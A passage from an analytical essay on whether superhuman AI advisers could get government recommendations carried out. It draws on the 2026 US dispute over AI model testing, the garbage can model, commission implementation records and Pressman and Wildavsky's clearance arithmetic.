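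Both sides had respectable arguments. Commerce's supporters said that CAISI had built a robust testing system and hired experts with advanced degrees. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, knows far more about hacking. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have early access to the best hacking tools, but that he also wanted a role for Commerce. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thought the spy agencies should help but not be in charge of the work, because no agency has all the expertise. The NSA, for instance, does not specialise in judging whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The Pentagon was a possible third tester. A week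 before the Post's report, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for it to test the models that federal, state and local governments use.

On 5 May the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Within days the announcement disappeared from the department's website, as Reuters reporters confirmed in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios, in *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), that CAISI staff had been told without explanation to remove the page. The White House and the Commerce Department declined to comment on the record.

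President Trump planned to sign an order on reviewing AI models that month but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar until March, talked him out of signing in a last-minute call (reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on banks, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then urged him to sign a slimmer version.

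Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* said early versions of the draft would have required companies to share models before release, but The Washington Times (2026) described a draft that had already made this voluntary. Under the order Trump signed on 2 June, companies may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and officials may not treat this as a licensing requirement. The order gave work to agencies including the Treasury, the NSA and the part of Commerce that houses CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

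The next week, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to unnamed people in another Wall Street Journal article, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times). They named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those who gave the instruction. Some officials took it as a sign that he wanted more control over testing, and complained that the order created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said on the record that the entire administration was working closely together. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, asked the government to strengthen it. Senator Ted Budd also defended its research in a letter, with copies to the Treasury and the NSA (Budd, 2026).

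CAISI was short of leaders who could defend it. In April the administration replaced its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the commerce secretary (Khanna, 2026). Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a Commerce official said the department had decided to go in another direction. According to the Washington Post, as cited by MeriTalk, the White House had realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's demands. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as a Commerce spokesman confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), and the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director.

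The NSA used technical advice to defend its access to Anthropic's products after the Pentagon, its parent department, banned them. Senior NSA officials argued that without Anthropic's Mythos it would be much harder to detect and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the NSA was allowed to use Anthropic's products despite the ban.

Within weeks of the June order, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic, citing national security, and lifted them in early July. The Straits Times' sources saw this as an attempt by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to assert authority over AI policy. They said he also wanted technical expertise to be based at Commerce. The controls led Anthropic and OpenAI to treat the voluntary order as compulsory.

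By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent leader and was publishing no research. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, 2026). Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions.

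Commerce seems to have kept much of the testing but lost control of what the public learns from it. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the department was managing the reviews, which had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had settled its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September.

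The sums involved suggest that Wilson was right about motives here. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In May the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy AI chips for the spy agencies, according to current and former officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). No agency needed CAISI's budget. Control of testing mattered much more, because the agency that tests a model gets it early. For the NSA, which was testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks, such a model is also a weapon.

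Competition for authority explains only part of the quarrel. Sacks warned that overzealous testing would slow the industry no matter who ran the tests. Bessent and Cairncross both wanted stronger safeguards, yet Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between them in June. Heads of AI companies also took their objections directly to the president.

### Would the agencies' advisers agree?

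Suppose CAISI and the NSA had each used a superhuman adviser in May 2026. Shulman expects honest advisers to converge on the facts, even when rivals build them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined Grok, the AI from Elon Musk's company, telling conservatives who distrust vaccines that their distrust was killing conservative voters in particular. He also thinks people will find it easier to check how an AI works than to check a person's motives. But he conceded that people might doubt ChatGPT's advice if it recommended a regulation that favoured its maker.

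A theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976 supports Shulman's view. If two rational people start with the same beliefs, and each one's estimate is common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Two advisers that shared their estimates freely should therefore reach the same one, although their agreement would be less reassuring if both relied on the same model. But agencies often don't share freely. The NSA might keep its estimate secret to hide what it knows about a foreign network, and Commerce might have promised a company to keep its test results confidential.

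Even full agreement on the facts could leave the advisers recommending opposite things. Suppose both conclude that there is a 4% chance that criminals will use a new model for a major attack if its developer releases it now, and that a month's delay would prevent this. If an attack would be L times as bad as a needless delay, delaying is the better choice when

p × L > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + L)

where p is the chance of an attack. Suppose the NSA regards an attack as 50 times as bad as a needless delay. Its threshold is then about 2%, so its adviser recommends waiting. Commerce, which worries about losing customers to Chinese companies, puts the figure at 10. Its threshold is about 9%, so its adviser recommends releasing the model. Neither adviser has made a mistake or told a lie.

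This would still be an improvement on 1960, when the services argued over how many missiles existed and the president could not tell how much of each forecast came from evidence and how much from the service's own interests. With good advisers, a president could learn that officials agree on the 4% and differ over whether an attack is 10 or 50 times as bad as a delay, which is a question for an elected leader.

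Agencies could still keep the president from getting a clear picture by asking their AI advisers different questions. The NSA could ask only how an attacker might use the model and get a long list. Commerce could ask only what a month's delay would cost American companies and get a dollar figure. Both reports would be accurate, but the president would have no way of weighing the list against the figure. He could ask both advisers the same question if somebody on his staff noticed that the agencies had asked different ones.

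Agencies would still compete for the right to test, because the tester gets early access to the model as well as the test results. The advisers might jointly recommend that the NSA test for hacking and Commerce for biological weapons. Scott Kupor, co-chair of the president's new AI task force, told Curi in October that the government might divide AI regulation among agencies. An official who wants a larger budget could accept half the job for enough money, but one who wants autonomy might keep arguing for all of it, because splitting the job would mean sharing each model with a rival during the same 30 days.

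## Recommendations without an owner: the garbage can model

Commerce officials and the spy agencies fought over testing AI models because each side wanted the job, but some jobs attract nobody. No ministry in the wastewater case would suffer much if the sampling never began, so a recommendation that the prime minister has accepted could pass from meeting to meeting until people forgot it. The garbage can model, which dates from 1972, explains this better than bargaining does, because officials bargain over things they care about. The model describes how organizations make decisions without solving the problems that people brought to them.

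### Four streams

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) based the model in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* on studies of universities. They called universities "organized anarchies" because the members have inconsistent goals, don't fully understand how the organization works, and drift in and out of decisions depending on what else they have to do. They thought almost every organization is like this some of the time, and that public bodies show it especially clearly.

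Cohen and colleagues thought that problems, solutions, people and occasions for choice reach an organization separately, each on its own schedule. Occasions for choice are moments when people expect the organization to decide something, such as when there is a contract to sign or a vacancy to fill. Most people imagine that somebody starts with a problem, finds several solutions and picks the best, but a solution may well be older than the problem. For example, somebody who already has computers to sell looks for offices that might need one, such as a slow payroll office.

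In this model, the garbage can is an occasion for making a decision, such as a meeting. People throw in whatever problems and solutions they have with them, and the decision depends on what is in the can at the time. A meeting about a new laboratory may turn into an argument about parking because the people who came were angry about parking.

### How the simulation works

Cohen and colleagues wrote a computer simulation with ten decision-makers, ten choices and 20 problems, and ran it for 20 periods. One choice and two problems arrived in each of the first ten periods. Together, the decision-makers had 5.5 units of energy per period, representing their time and attention. The program multiplied this by a "solution coefficient" of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, which reflected how easily people could find good solutions. That left 3.3 useful units per period, or 66 over the whole run.

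Every problem needed a fixed amount of energy. The program made a choice as soon as

energy spent on the choice ≥ energy needed by all the problems attached to it

In each period a decision-maker could work on only one choice, and the program sent him to the choice open to him that was closest to completion. It moved the problems by the same rule. Suppose each problem needs 2.2 units and all ten people work on a choice with two problems attached. The choice needs 4.4 units, so they finish it in the second period.

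A choice could end in three ways. In a decision by resolution, people worked on the choice until they had solved the problems attached to it. In a decision by oversight, they made the choice quickly while the problems were attached to other choices, and solved nothing. In a decision by flight, problems held up a choice until the program moved them to another that looked closer to completion. People could then make the first choice, but this also solved nothing.

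The program covered 81 kinds of organization, each with four different orders of arrival, which made 324 runs. The kinds differed in how much energy the problems needed, which problems and people could reach which choices, and whether senior people had more energy than junior ones. The share of choices that solved a problem depended heavily on the load:

| Load | Energy needed per problem | Energy needed for all 20 problems | Choices that solved a problem |
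|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.1 | 22 | 55% |
| Moderate | 2.2 | 44 | 30% |
| Heavy | 3.3 | 66 | 36% |

On average the simulated organizations made nine of their ten choices and left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. Even under a light load, when they had three times the energy they needed, they made 45% of their choices without solving anything. They had enough energy in total, but often spent it on one choice while the problem was attached to another.

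The rules about who could bring what to which meeting mattered a great deal. Under a moderate load, 4% of choices solved a problem when every problem could go to every choice, compared with 60% when each choice was open only to its own two problems. Giving a problem a fixed place to go is close to giving it an owner, though problems then tended to wait longer before anybody worked on them.

### Policy windows

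John Kingdon, an American political scientist, adapted the model to national government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his version, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, problems, policies and politics form separate streams. The streams occasionally come together in a policy window, a short period in which major change is possible.

According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), a policy window needs close attention to a problem, a workable solution, and policymakers with the motive and opportunity to choose it, all at the same time. Many windows open, but most close before anybody uses them. One reason is that attention often moves to the next problem before anyone has had time to work out an answer to the current one, so the answer has to exist beforehand.

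In Kingdon's account, the streams are joined by policy entrepreneurs, people inside or outside government who keep a favourite proposal ready and attach it to a suitable problem when a window opens. He compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave". Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* takes this to mean that entrepreneurs' surroundings matter more than anything they do.

This kind of disorder isn't always bad for new ideas. *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process* (2021) points out that American policymaking looked chaotic in the 1960s and 1970s, when Congress passed a historic number of major laws. In the early 2000s the process was more orderly and Congress achieved little.

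### Does the simulation represent the theory?

In *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001), Bendor, Moe and Shotts reran the program almost thirty years later and concluded that it was incompatible with the theory. In the verbal account, people, problems and solutions meet partly by luck. In the program, people and problems move together, because all of them go to the choice nearest completion. The program represents solutions only through the coefficient of 0.6.

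Their rerun also uncovered a stranger fault, which Fioretti and Lomi (2008) explain in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. When the problems left a choice, everybody working on it left in the same period. The program then recorded a decision with no problems attached and nobody present.

Olsen (2001), in *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, replied that the critics' plan for rescuing the theory was alien to its spirit. According to Fioretti and Lomi, he also defended the lockstep movement as a deliberate way to convey how members of an organization repeatedly meet the same problems without solving them. Fioretti and Lomi weren't satisfied, because the original paper had presented the repeated meetings as a finding.

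They built a new version in which participants, choices, solutions and problems move separately and at random across a grid. Most decisions were still made by oversight under every setting they tried. In one test, 63% of the problems participants met were ones they had met before. But three of the original eight conclusions did not hold, including the reassuring one that organizations solve important problems first.

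The new version answers the complaint about lockstep, but its rules make decisions by oversight more common than decisions that solve problems. Oversight needs only a participant, a choice and a solution on the same square, while solving a problem needs the problem there too, and chance brings three things together more often than four. Officials don't wander at random. *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (Glynn, Greve and Rao, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment that tested the original rule about attention on real people. The subjects went to the choice nearest completion 57% of the time and to the one furthest from it 34% of the time.

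So the percentages describe computer simulations and are not estimates for a real ministry. The remaining, more modest claim is that an organization can make many decisions without solving its problems, and that a problem's chances of being solved depend on what else people are dealing with at the time.

### Cheap solutions and scarce attention

A superhuman adviser would make good solutions very easy to get. In the original program, the most this could do is raise the solution coefficient from 0.6 to 1, which is equivalent to making every problem 40% easier. A problem under the heavy load would then need the equivalent of 1.98 units instead of 3.3, slightly less than under the moderate load. Organizations solved problems in 30% of their choices under the moderate load and 36% under the heavy load, so perfect solutions might not have helped those under the heavy load. Organizations under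 a moderate load would gain more, because their problems would become almost as easy as those under the light load, where organizations solved problems in 55% of their choices. These estimates are rough, because the original runs did not include these exact values and their results vary irregularly.

Free solutions would also increase the number of proposals competing for a decision. Glynn and colleagues treat an organization as a queue, in which staff prepare solutions and a manager must approve each one. If proposals arrive at random and the manager takes them in order, the average time a proposal spends with the manager is

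1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number the manager can settle in a week and λ is the number that arrive. Suppose a prime minister can settle ten a week. With five arriving, a proposal takes about a day and a half, and with nine it takes a week. When ten or more arrive, the pile grows without limit.

If AI advisers in every ministry sent the prime minister a hundred excellent proposals a week, at least ninety would get no decision. No leader would take them strictly in order, so those that did would mostly be ones that a minister had called about or that were in that morning's news. A recommendation without a sponsor would lose out to equally well-argued ones that had one. It would probably do worse than it does today, when good proposals are hard to write and it has fewer to compete with.

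Glynn and colleagues suggest letting well-informed staff act without approval, which shortens the queue. A good adviser would make this safer, since a junior official could check with it first. But the method works only for decisions within one office. The wastewater programme needs several ministries to change what they do, and only someone above all of them can make that decision.

AI staff could also attend every meeting, so total attention might not stay fixed. The original program had a table of ones and zeros recording who was allowed to take part in each choice. Under present laws, an AI system would have a zero for every important choice. It could prepare the minister's decision and remind her of it daily, but she would still have to make it.

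### The wastewater plan in both versions

In the invented case, the prime minister accepts the advice in March and asks the ministries to deal with it. In April it comes up in the health ministry's budget meeting. The officials could settle their other business that afternoon, but working out who pays the inspectors would take another month, so somebody suggests moving the advice to the environment ministry's review of sewage works, due in June. That review is also nearly finished, and its chairman thinks the matter needs a joint committee. By December, four meetings have discussed the programme and made their other decisions on time, but nobody has taken a sample. This is flight, and the advice is likely to be ignored. Many recommendations from commissions that disband after reporting are left in much the same position, with nobody responsible for bringing them up again.

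A defender of AI advice could reply that the adviser doesn't need to win in April, because it can wait. Human policy entrepreneurs have only one or two favourite proposals, and they retire or lose interest. An AI adviser could keep a complete plan for every problem it knows of and update each one every night. Suppose that in the second year a new disease breaks out in a neighbouring country and leads the news for three weeks, and the health minister has to tell parliament what she is doing about it. Her staff would need months to design a programme. The adviser can give her a costed one that morning, and because she needs something to announce, the plan now has a sponsor. If most windows close unused partly because no answer is ready, this is a large improvement.

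The adviser could also use smaller openings, such as the renewal of inspectors' contracts. These come up on known dates, and the adviser could have the extra bottle written into the next one. The simulations give this tactic some support. In both the 1972 program and Fioretti and Lomi's version, people solved fewer problems through important choices than through minor ones, though in the newer version this happened only because everybody had access to the minor ones.

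But interest groups can have AI advisers too. On the morning a disease outbreak leads the news, a maker of airport scanners, a vaccine company and the hospitals would each have a finished plan, so having one would no longer be an advantage. The prime minister's own AI adviser could rank the plans honestly, and a prime minister who trusted it might choose correctly within the hour. The garbage can model doesn't include such an adviser, so its predictions are weakest in this case.

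The disease that opens a policy window also tends to determine which programme gets adopted. The minister will be asked about the disease in the news, so she will want a programme that tests for it, while the adviser's aim was to detect organisms nobody has identified. The best window, an outbreak at home, opens only after the first patients have reached a hospital.

The United States went through something similar with COVID-19. The emergency led researchers and utilities to volunteer, and a national system for testing sewage came out of it, according to *National Wastewater Surveillance for Infectious Diseases Worthy of Further Investment* (2023) from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The system was ad hoc and concentrated in large cities, and emergency money paid for much of it, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *New report calls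 for unified, national wastewater surveillance system* (2023). The National Academies wanted a strategic plan, predictable federal funding, and special sites such as airports and zoos to catch new pathogens. In September 2024, some 20 months later, they were still recommending how to move from the pandemic system to a "forward-looking" one (Fuller, *National Wastewater Surveillance Strengthens U.S. Public Health Efforts and Future Pandemic Prevention*, 2024).

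That is one country and one window, and no AI had a plan waiting, but it does suggest what the adviser should ask for in the three weeks it has the minister's attention. Sampling could start quickly with volunteers, as it did in America. A law giving health officials the right to enter sewage works, and five years of funding that the next minister can't easily cancel, are much harder to get in an ordinary year. The adviser might do best to put the law and the funding first in the plan, even though the minister would rather announce how many cities will be sampled.

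## How often commission recommendations are carried out

The closest human counterpart to an adviser outside every agency is a temporary commission. A president or legislature asks a few respected people to study a problem and then publishes their report. The political scientist Jordan Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), defines such a commission as a temporary panel with at least one private citizen among its members, purely advisory powers and at most four years to report. Its members can't spend public money or give officials orders, and a superhuman adviser would start in the same position. But commissioners are sometimes wrong, so their record is only a rough guide to how correct advice would fare. The physicist Sidney Drell, who served on many panels, told Tama that their batting averages were worse than those of good baseball players, who get a hit about three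 times in ten.

### Intelligence reform before September 2001

*Spying Blind* (Zegart 2007) traces what American intelligence agencies did with advice they received between the fall of the Soviet Union and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zegart found twelve unclassified studies containing 340 recommendations about intelligence. For each recommendation, she consulted at least two sources, including agency officials and people who had worked on the studies. When the sources disagreed, she recorded the answer that gave the agencies more credit.

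| What agencies had done by September 2001 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it out fully | 35 | 10% |
| Carried it out partly | 30 | 9% |
| Carried it out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| Nothing | 268 | 79% |

Several of the 35 successes had only asked for more study of a problem.

One failure fits the third premise closely, because a leader had accepted the advice. Six of the studies recommended that intelligence officers spend time working in other agencies, and three of those recommended making it a condition of promotion to senior rank. In the late 1990s George Tenet, who ran the CIA and nominally led the other intelligence agencies, announced that condition. Every agency, including the CIA, ignored him. Tenet controlled less than 20% of the intelligence budget, and the defense secretary controlled the rest. A superhuman adviser's agreement would have added little,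 because Tenet was already convinced.

Zegart's 10% success rate covers more than commissions. Commissions of prominent outsiders produced only six of the twelve studies and 97 of the 340 recommendations. The other recommendations came from think tanks, congressional staff and the executive branch, including 54 from the FBI's own strategic plan. No government could have carried out all 340, because nine of the studies recommended more aggressive use of human spies and one recommended less.

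### The effect of a crisis

Tama was more hopeful after studying all 51 American national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a published exchange between Tama and three reviewers, describes his two measures. He checked whether the government had adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials and asked them to rate a commission's impact from one to five. The commissions' average scores ranged from 1.33, for a 1992 panel on women in the armed forces, to 4.61, for the 9/11 Commission, with a median of 2.95.

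The most important condition for success was a recent disaster or scandal. Commissions that presidents or Congress appointed after a crisis, even mainly to take pressure off a politician, changed more than those set up in quiet times to promote a policy, which usually changed little. Tama argues that a crisis makes existing arrangements unpopular, and a unanimous report then gives politicians something to agree on. Commissions also did better if the executive branch appointed them or if they had a narrow task, partly because they could finish before attention moved on.

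In February 2004, facing criticism because investigators had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, President Bush appointed a commission led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge. It made 74 proposals in March 2005. Bush ordered agency heads to tell Frances Townsend, his homeland security adviser, how they planned to respond to each one. She met with them often over the following months and pressed them on the proposals they resisted. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, opposed combining the bureau's intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions into a single service, partly because of who would control its budget. The FBI had such a service within a year, and a senior FBI official agreed that the commission's report was the reason. Tama argues in the abstract of a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, that presidents can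 use commissions to assert power over agencies.

Tama and Zegart disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tama counted a recommendation as a success if the government adopted it, while Zegart counted it only if it was carried out. Most of the studies she examined also appeared when there was no crisis. Tama reports that Thomas Wolanin's 1975 study of 99 commissions found that the government had acted on at least one important recommendation from about half of them. This older figure looks better than Tama's or Zegart's because it counts commissions rather than recommendations. If a commission makes seven important recommendations and each has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52%. A government that ignored nine important recommendations in ten could therefore still produce Wolanin's result.

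Tama's scores have their own weaknesses. He had between two and twenty interviews per commission, with a median of six, and commissioners may overrate their work. Loch Johnson, a reviewer in Holsti and colleagues, complained that a 2000 commission on terrorism scored 3.08 although the government adopted none of its main proposals in the next year and a half. A 1996 commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, though Johnson thought it had quietly improved the agencies. He had worked for that commission's chairman, so he isn't neutral either. It is also hard to separate a commission's influence from that of the crisis. After the 2001 attacks, Congress would probably have made changes without any report, though perhaps not the same ones.

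### The 9/11 Commission's advice after 22 years

The 9/11 Commission made 41 recommendations in July 2004, and its members kept campaigning for them after it closed. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) describes what happened to the recommendations on intelligence and border screening but gives no overall success rate.

The government acted fastest on recommendations to create new organizations. Bush set up a National Counterterrorism Center about a month after the report. That same year, Congress wrote the center into law and created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the intelligence agencies. But Johnson writes that legislators, responding to Defense Department complaints, stripped the director of meaningful control over budgets and staff. In 2011 the commission's two leaders still considered the director's authority ambiguous.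 The director is by law the president's main intelligence adviser, but some presidents have preferred to listen to the head of the CIA.

The commission had more success with its smaller request that the government publish the total it spends on national intelligence, which meant one office had to release one number. Congress required this in 2007, and the director's office published the figure that autumn.

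The commission also wanted the Pentagon to take over the CIA's paramilitary operations. Bush asked the two organizations what they thought, and their heads wrote a joint letter opposing the change, even though the Pentagon would have gained the work. The government never made the transfer, and Congress adopted only some of the changes that the commission proposed for congressional committees.

Some recommendations were carried out but didn't last. Congress created a center to counter the spread of weapons of mass destruction in 2004 and later gave it responsibility for biological threats. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called the center redundant and absorbed most of it. The recommendation would have counted as carried out in 2024 but might not today.

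Border screening shows that clear instructions do not guarantee results. The commission told the Department of Homeland Security to complete, "as quickly as possible", a system that checks fingerprints or faces when foreigners enter and leave the country. In 2008 Congress withheld money until the department showed how it would proceed, and in 2015 and 2018 it raised visa fees to help pay for the work. In 2017 President Trump ordered the department to hurry. Officials now check most arriving travellers this way, but the House Intelligence Committee found that exit checks were not fully in place for any type of border crossing. It mainly blamed infrastructure and practical difficulties.

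The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, had no disaster to build support for its proposals. Its staff drafted legislation to go with them, and Congress included some in its annual defence acts. Others were not adopted, including a technology council under the vice president and an academy to train digital experts for the government. Congress moved the Pentagon's AI office closer to the top, as the commission had wanted, by having it report to the deputy secretary, but the Pentagon's reorganization of August 2025 reversed this.

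### Inquiries in Britain and Australia

Most British inquiries have no reliable success rate because nobody tracked whether their recommendations were carried out. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 68 public inquiries between 1990 and 2017 and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six (*How Public Inquiries Can Lead to Change*, 2017). A House of Lords committee complained of the same gap in 2024 and proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor what governments do after an inquiry. Hallett's Covid-19 inquiry asks governments to reply to its recommendations within six months, though a minister can meet that deadline with a letter, without carrying any of them out.

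In 1991 an Australian royal commission on the deaths of Aboriginal people in custody made 339 recommendations. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed all of them for the Australian government and reported in 2018 that governments had fully carried out 64% and ignored 6%. A group of academics objected that the review relied heavily on what governments said they had done and paid too little attention to results. One of the commission's central aims was to send fewer Aboriginal people to prison, but the Indigenous share of Australia's prisoners rose from about 14% in 1991 to about 28% in 2018.

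### Recommendations that somebody keeps checking

Two American bodies report much higher rates. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, addresses each recommendation to a named official. The head of that official's agency has 180 days to tell Congress what the agency has done about it. GAO keeps checking, and after four years it calculates the share of recommendations that agencies have carried out. That share has mostly been between 70% and 80% in recent years.

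The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft, rail and other transport accidents, but it can't make rules. It sends its recommendations to particular regulators, companies and local governments and grades their replies. The board says that about four in five of its recommendations lead to action it finds acceptable.

The gap between Zegart's 10% and GAO's 75% may partly reflect differences in what was recommended. Making someone responsible for the commissions' recommendations and following up might therefore not have raised their rate to 75%. GAO's recommendations are often small, such as telling an agency to update its guidance or collect better data, and agencies can comment on a draft before GAO publishes it. GAO also reports its success rate to Congress, which gives it a reason to recommend things that agencies will do. Commissions usually get the problems that agencies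 have failed to solve.

Advisory bodies can have very different success rates just because some give easier advice than others. Suppose a government carries out 90% of easy recommendations and 20% of hard ones, no matter who makes them. An audit body with eight easy recommendations and two hard ones would have a success rate of 76%, while a commission with two easy and eight hard would have a rate of 34%.

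The share of recommendations counted as carried out also depends on the time allowed. After a 1969 collision in Connecticut, the safety board began calling for systems that automatically stop trains. Congress required them in 2008, weeks after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people. It set a deadline of 2015 and later extended it, and the railways finished at the end of 2020. The board had recipients for its advice and kept repeating it, but progress still depended on a disaster. The recommendation would count as a success if there were no time limit, but as a failure under GAO's four-year measure.

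### What an AI adviser could copy

Commissions usually disband before their advice is carried out, and Tama gives this as a reason not to blame them for what happens next. An AI adviser could stay and, like Townsend, oversee the work on every recommendation the prime minister accepts.

In the wastewater case, the adviser would have to be careful about what it checked. The health ministry's distorted programme looked successful from the outside, so an official with a checklist would have recorded the advice as carried out. It would be better to tell the ministry to sample forty sewage works every week from 1 March and read all the genetic material in each sample. The adviser could then look at the laboratory's data instead of asking the ministry about its progress.

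Follow-up probably helps most when the person asking speaks for the leader, as Townsend did. The evidence doesn't show how much it would help with hard problems. GAO can name an owner partly because most of the matters it audits already belong to an agency, whereas sewage monitoring falls between three ministries. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would take similar recommendations, give owners and deadlines to some of them at random, and compare the results.

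A superhuman adviser might also lack the political credibility that made some commissions influential. Tama concluded that commissions succeed mainly because politicians of both parties find them credible, and much less because of their specialised knowledge. He wrote in The Wilson Quarterly (2011) that more than two-thirds of the panels he studied issued unanimous final reports. An AI system could earn some of this credibility by being right for years, but it would have no senior party figures to vouch for it unless leaders recruited some.

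Commissions often repeat ideas that other people had first. One reviewer in Holsti and colleagues traces the idea of a Director of National Intelligence to a 1971 government report or earlier. A superhuman adviser could have made a better case for it that year. Congress did not create the post until 2004, after the September 11 attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people, and it left the new director without the powers that the Defense Department wanted to keep.

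## Approvals in sequence, veto points and legislative committees

Frances Townsend could press agency heads to act on a commission's proposals because she and they all worked for the president. Many programmes also need the consent of people who don't, such as mayors, companies and legislators. A clearance is an approval that a proposal needs on its way to action, and a veto point is a place in the process where one person or body can stop it. Even a programme that nobody dislikes can fail if it needs enough clearances.

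### Seventy clearances in Oakland

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this argument in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration promised about $23 million for public works there, including an aircraft hangar and a shipping terminal, hoping to create some 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed people from minority groups. Almost everyone involved supported the plan. Three years later the agency had spent about $3 million, and few of the jobs existed.

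Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearances that the programme needed. If each clearance independently has the same probability *p* of being granted, the chance of obtaining all 70 is *p*⁷⁰.

| Chance of each clearance | Chance of all 70 | Clearances that bring the chance below half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 69 |
| 95% | 3% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |

Even if each official approves 95 of every 100 proposals, a programme that needs 14 independent approvals is more likely to fail than to succeed.

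According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a later essay on Pressman and Wildavsky's book, their main diagnosis was "the complexity of joint action". They listed reasons why people who agree with a goal still delay it. Some are busy with other projects or feel no urgency. Others disagree about who should lead, or support the programme but have no power to help it.

Pressman and Wildavsky also criticised the programme's design, under which the agency paid for buildings first and then had to persuade employers to hire the people the programme was meant to help. If it had instead paid part of the wages of each person hired, it would have needed fewer agreements. A superhuman adviser could have pointed this out in 1966. Finding the version of a policy that needs the fewest clearances may be the most useful thing such an adviser can do about them.

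### Asking again

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that people who fail to get an approval can ask again. If they have *k* independent tries at each clearance, their chance of obtaining all of them is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

If each try has a 95% chance of success, allowing two tries at each of the 70 clearances raises the chance of passing them all from 3% to 84%. Allowing a third raises it to 99%.

Bowen suggested other tactics too. Officials can package several clearances into one decision. If they grouped the 70 clearances into ten packages, each with a 95% chance of approval, the overall chance would be 60%. They can also shrink the policy. Dropping half the clearances would raise the overall chance from 3% to 17%. Or they can start a bandwagon, so that each approval makes the next one easier. If the first official has an 80% chance of agreeing, and each approval makes the next official a tenth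 less likely to refuse, the chance of obtaining all 70 clearances is about 12%. It would be about one in six million if every official had an 80% chance of agreeing.

All these figures depend on invented probabilities. Alexander (1989) reviewed the debate in *Improbable Implementation* and found no empirical basis for the estimates. He concluded that the paradox that programmes succeed at all depends on the model's assumptions.

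The assumption that approvals are independent is especially doubtful. Officials often follow the same minister. If all 70 did, and the minister had a 95% chance of favouring the programme, the chance of success would be 95% instead of 3%. But repeated requests to the same official are not independent either. An official who refuses on Monday because the programme would take away some of her staff will have the same reason to refuse on Tuesday.

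Suppose that four in five refusals have temporary causes, such as a lost form, and the rest are firm. If each clearance has a 95% chance of being granted on the first request, repeated requests can raise that chance to at most 99%, and the chance of obtaining all 70 clearances to at most about 49%.

A tireless adviser would be very good at dealing with temporary obstacles. It could notice an unread form, correct a mistake in it and send it back the same morning. It could also work out which official the others tend to follow and approach that person first. In the example, this would raise the chance of success from 3% to 49%. To raise it further, somebody would have to overrule the officials who firmly refuse, offer them something, or redesign the programme so that it doesn't need their approval.

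### What the approvals are for

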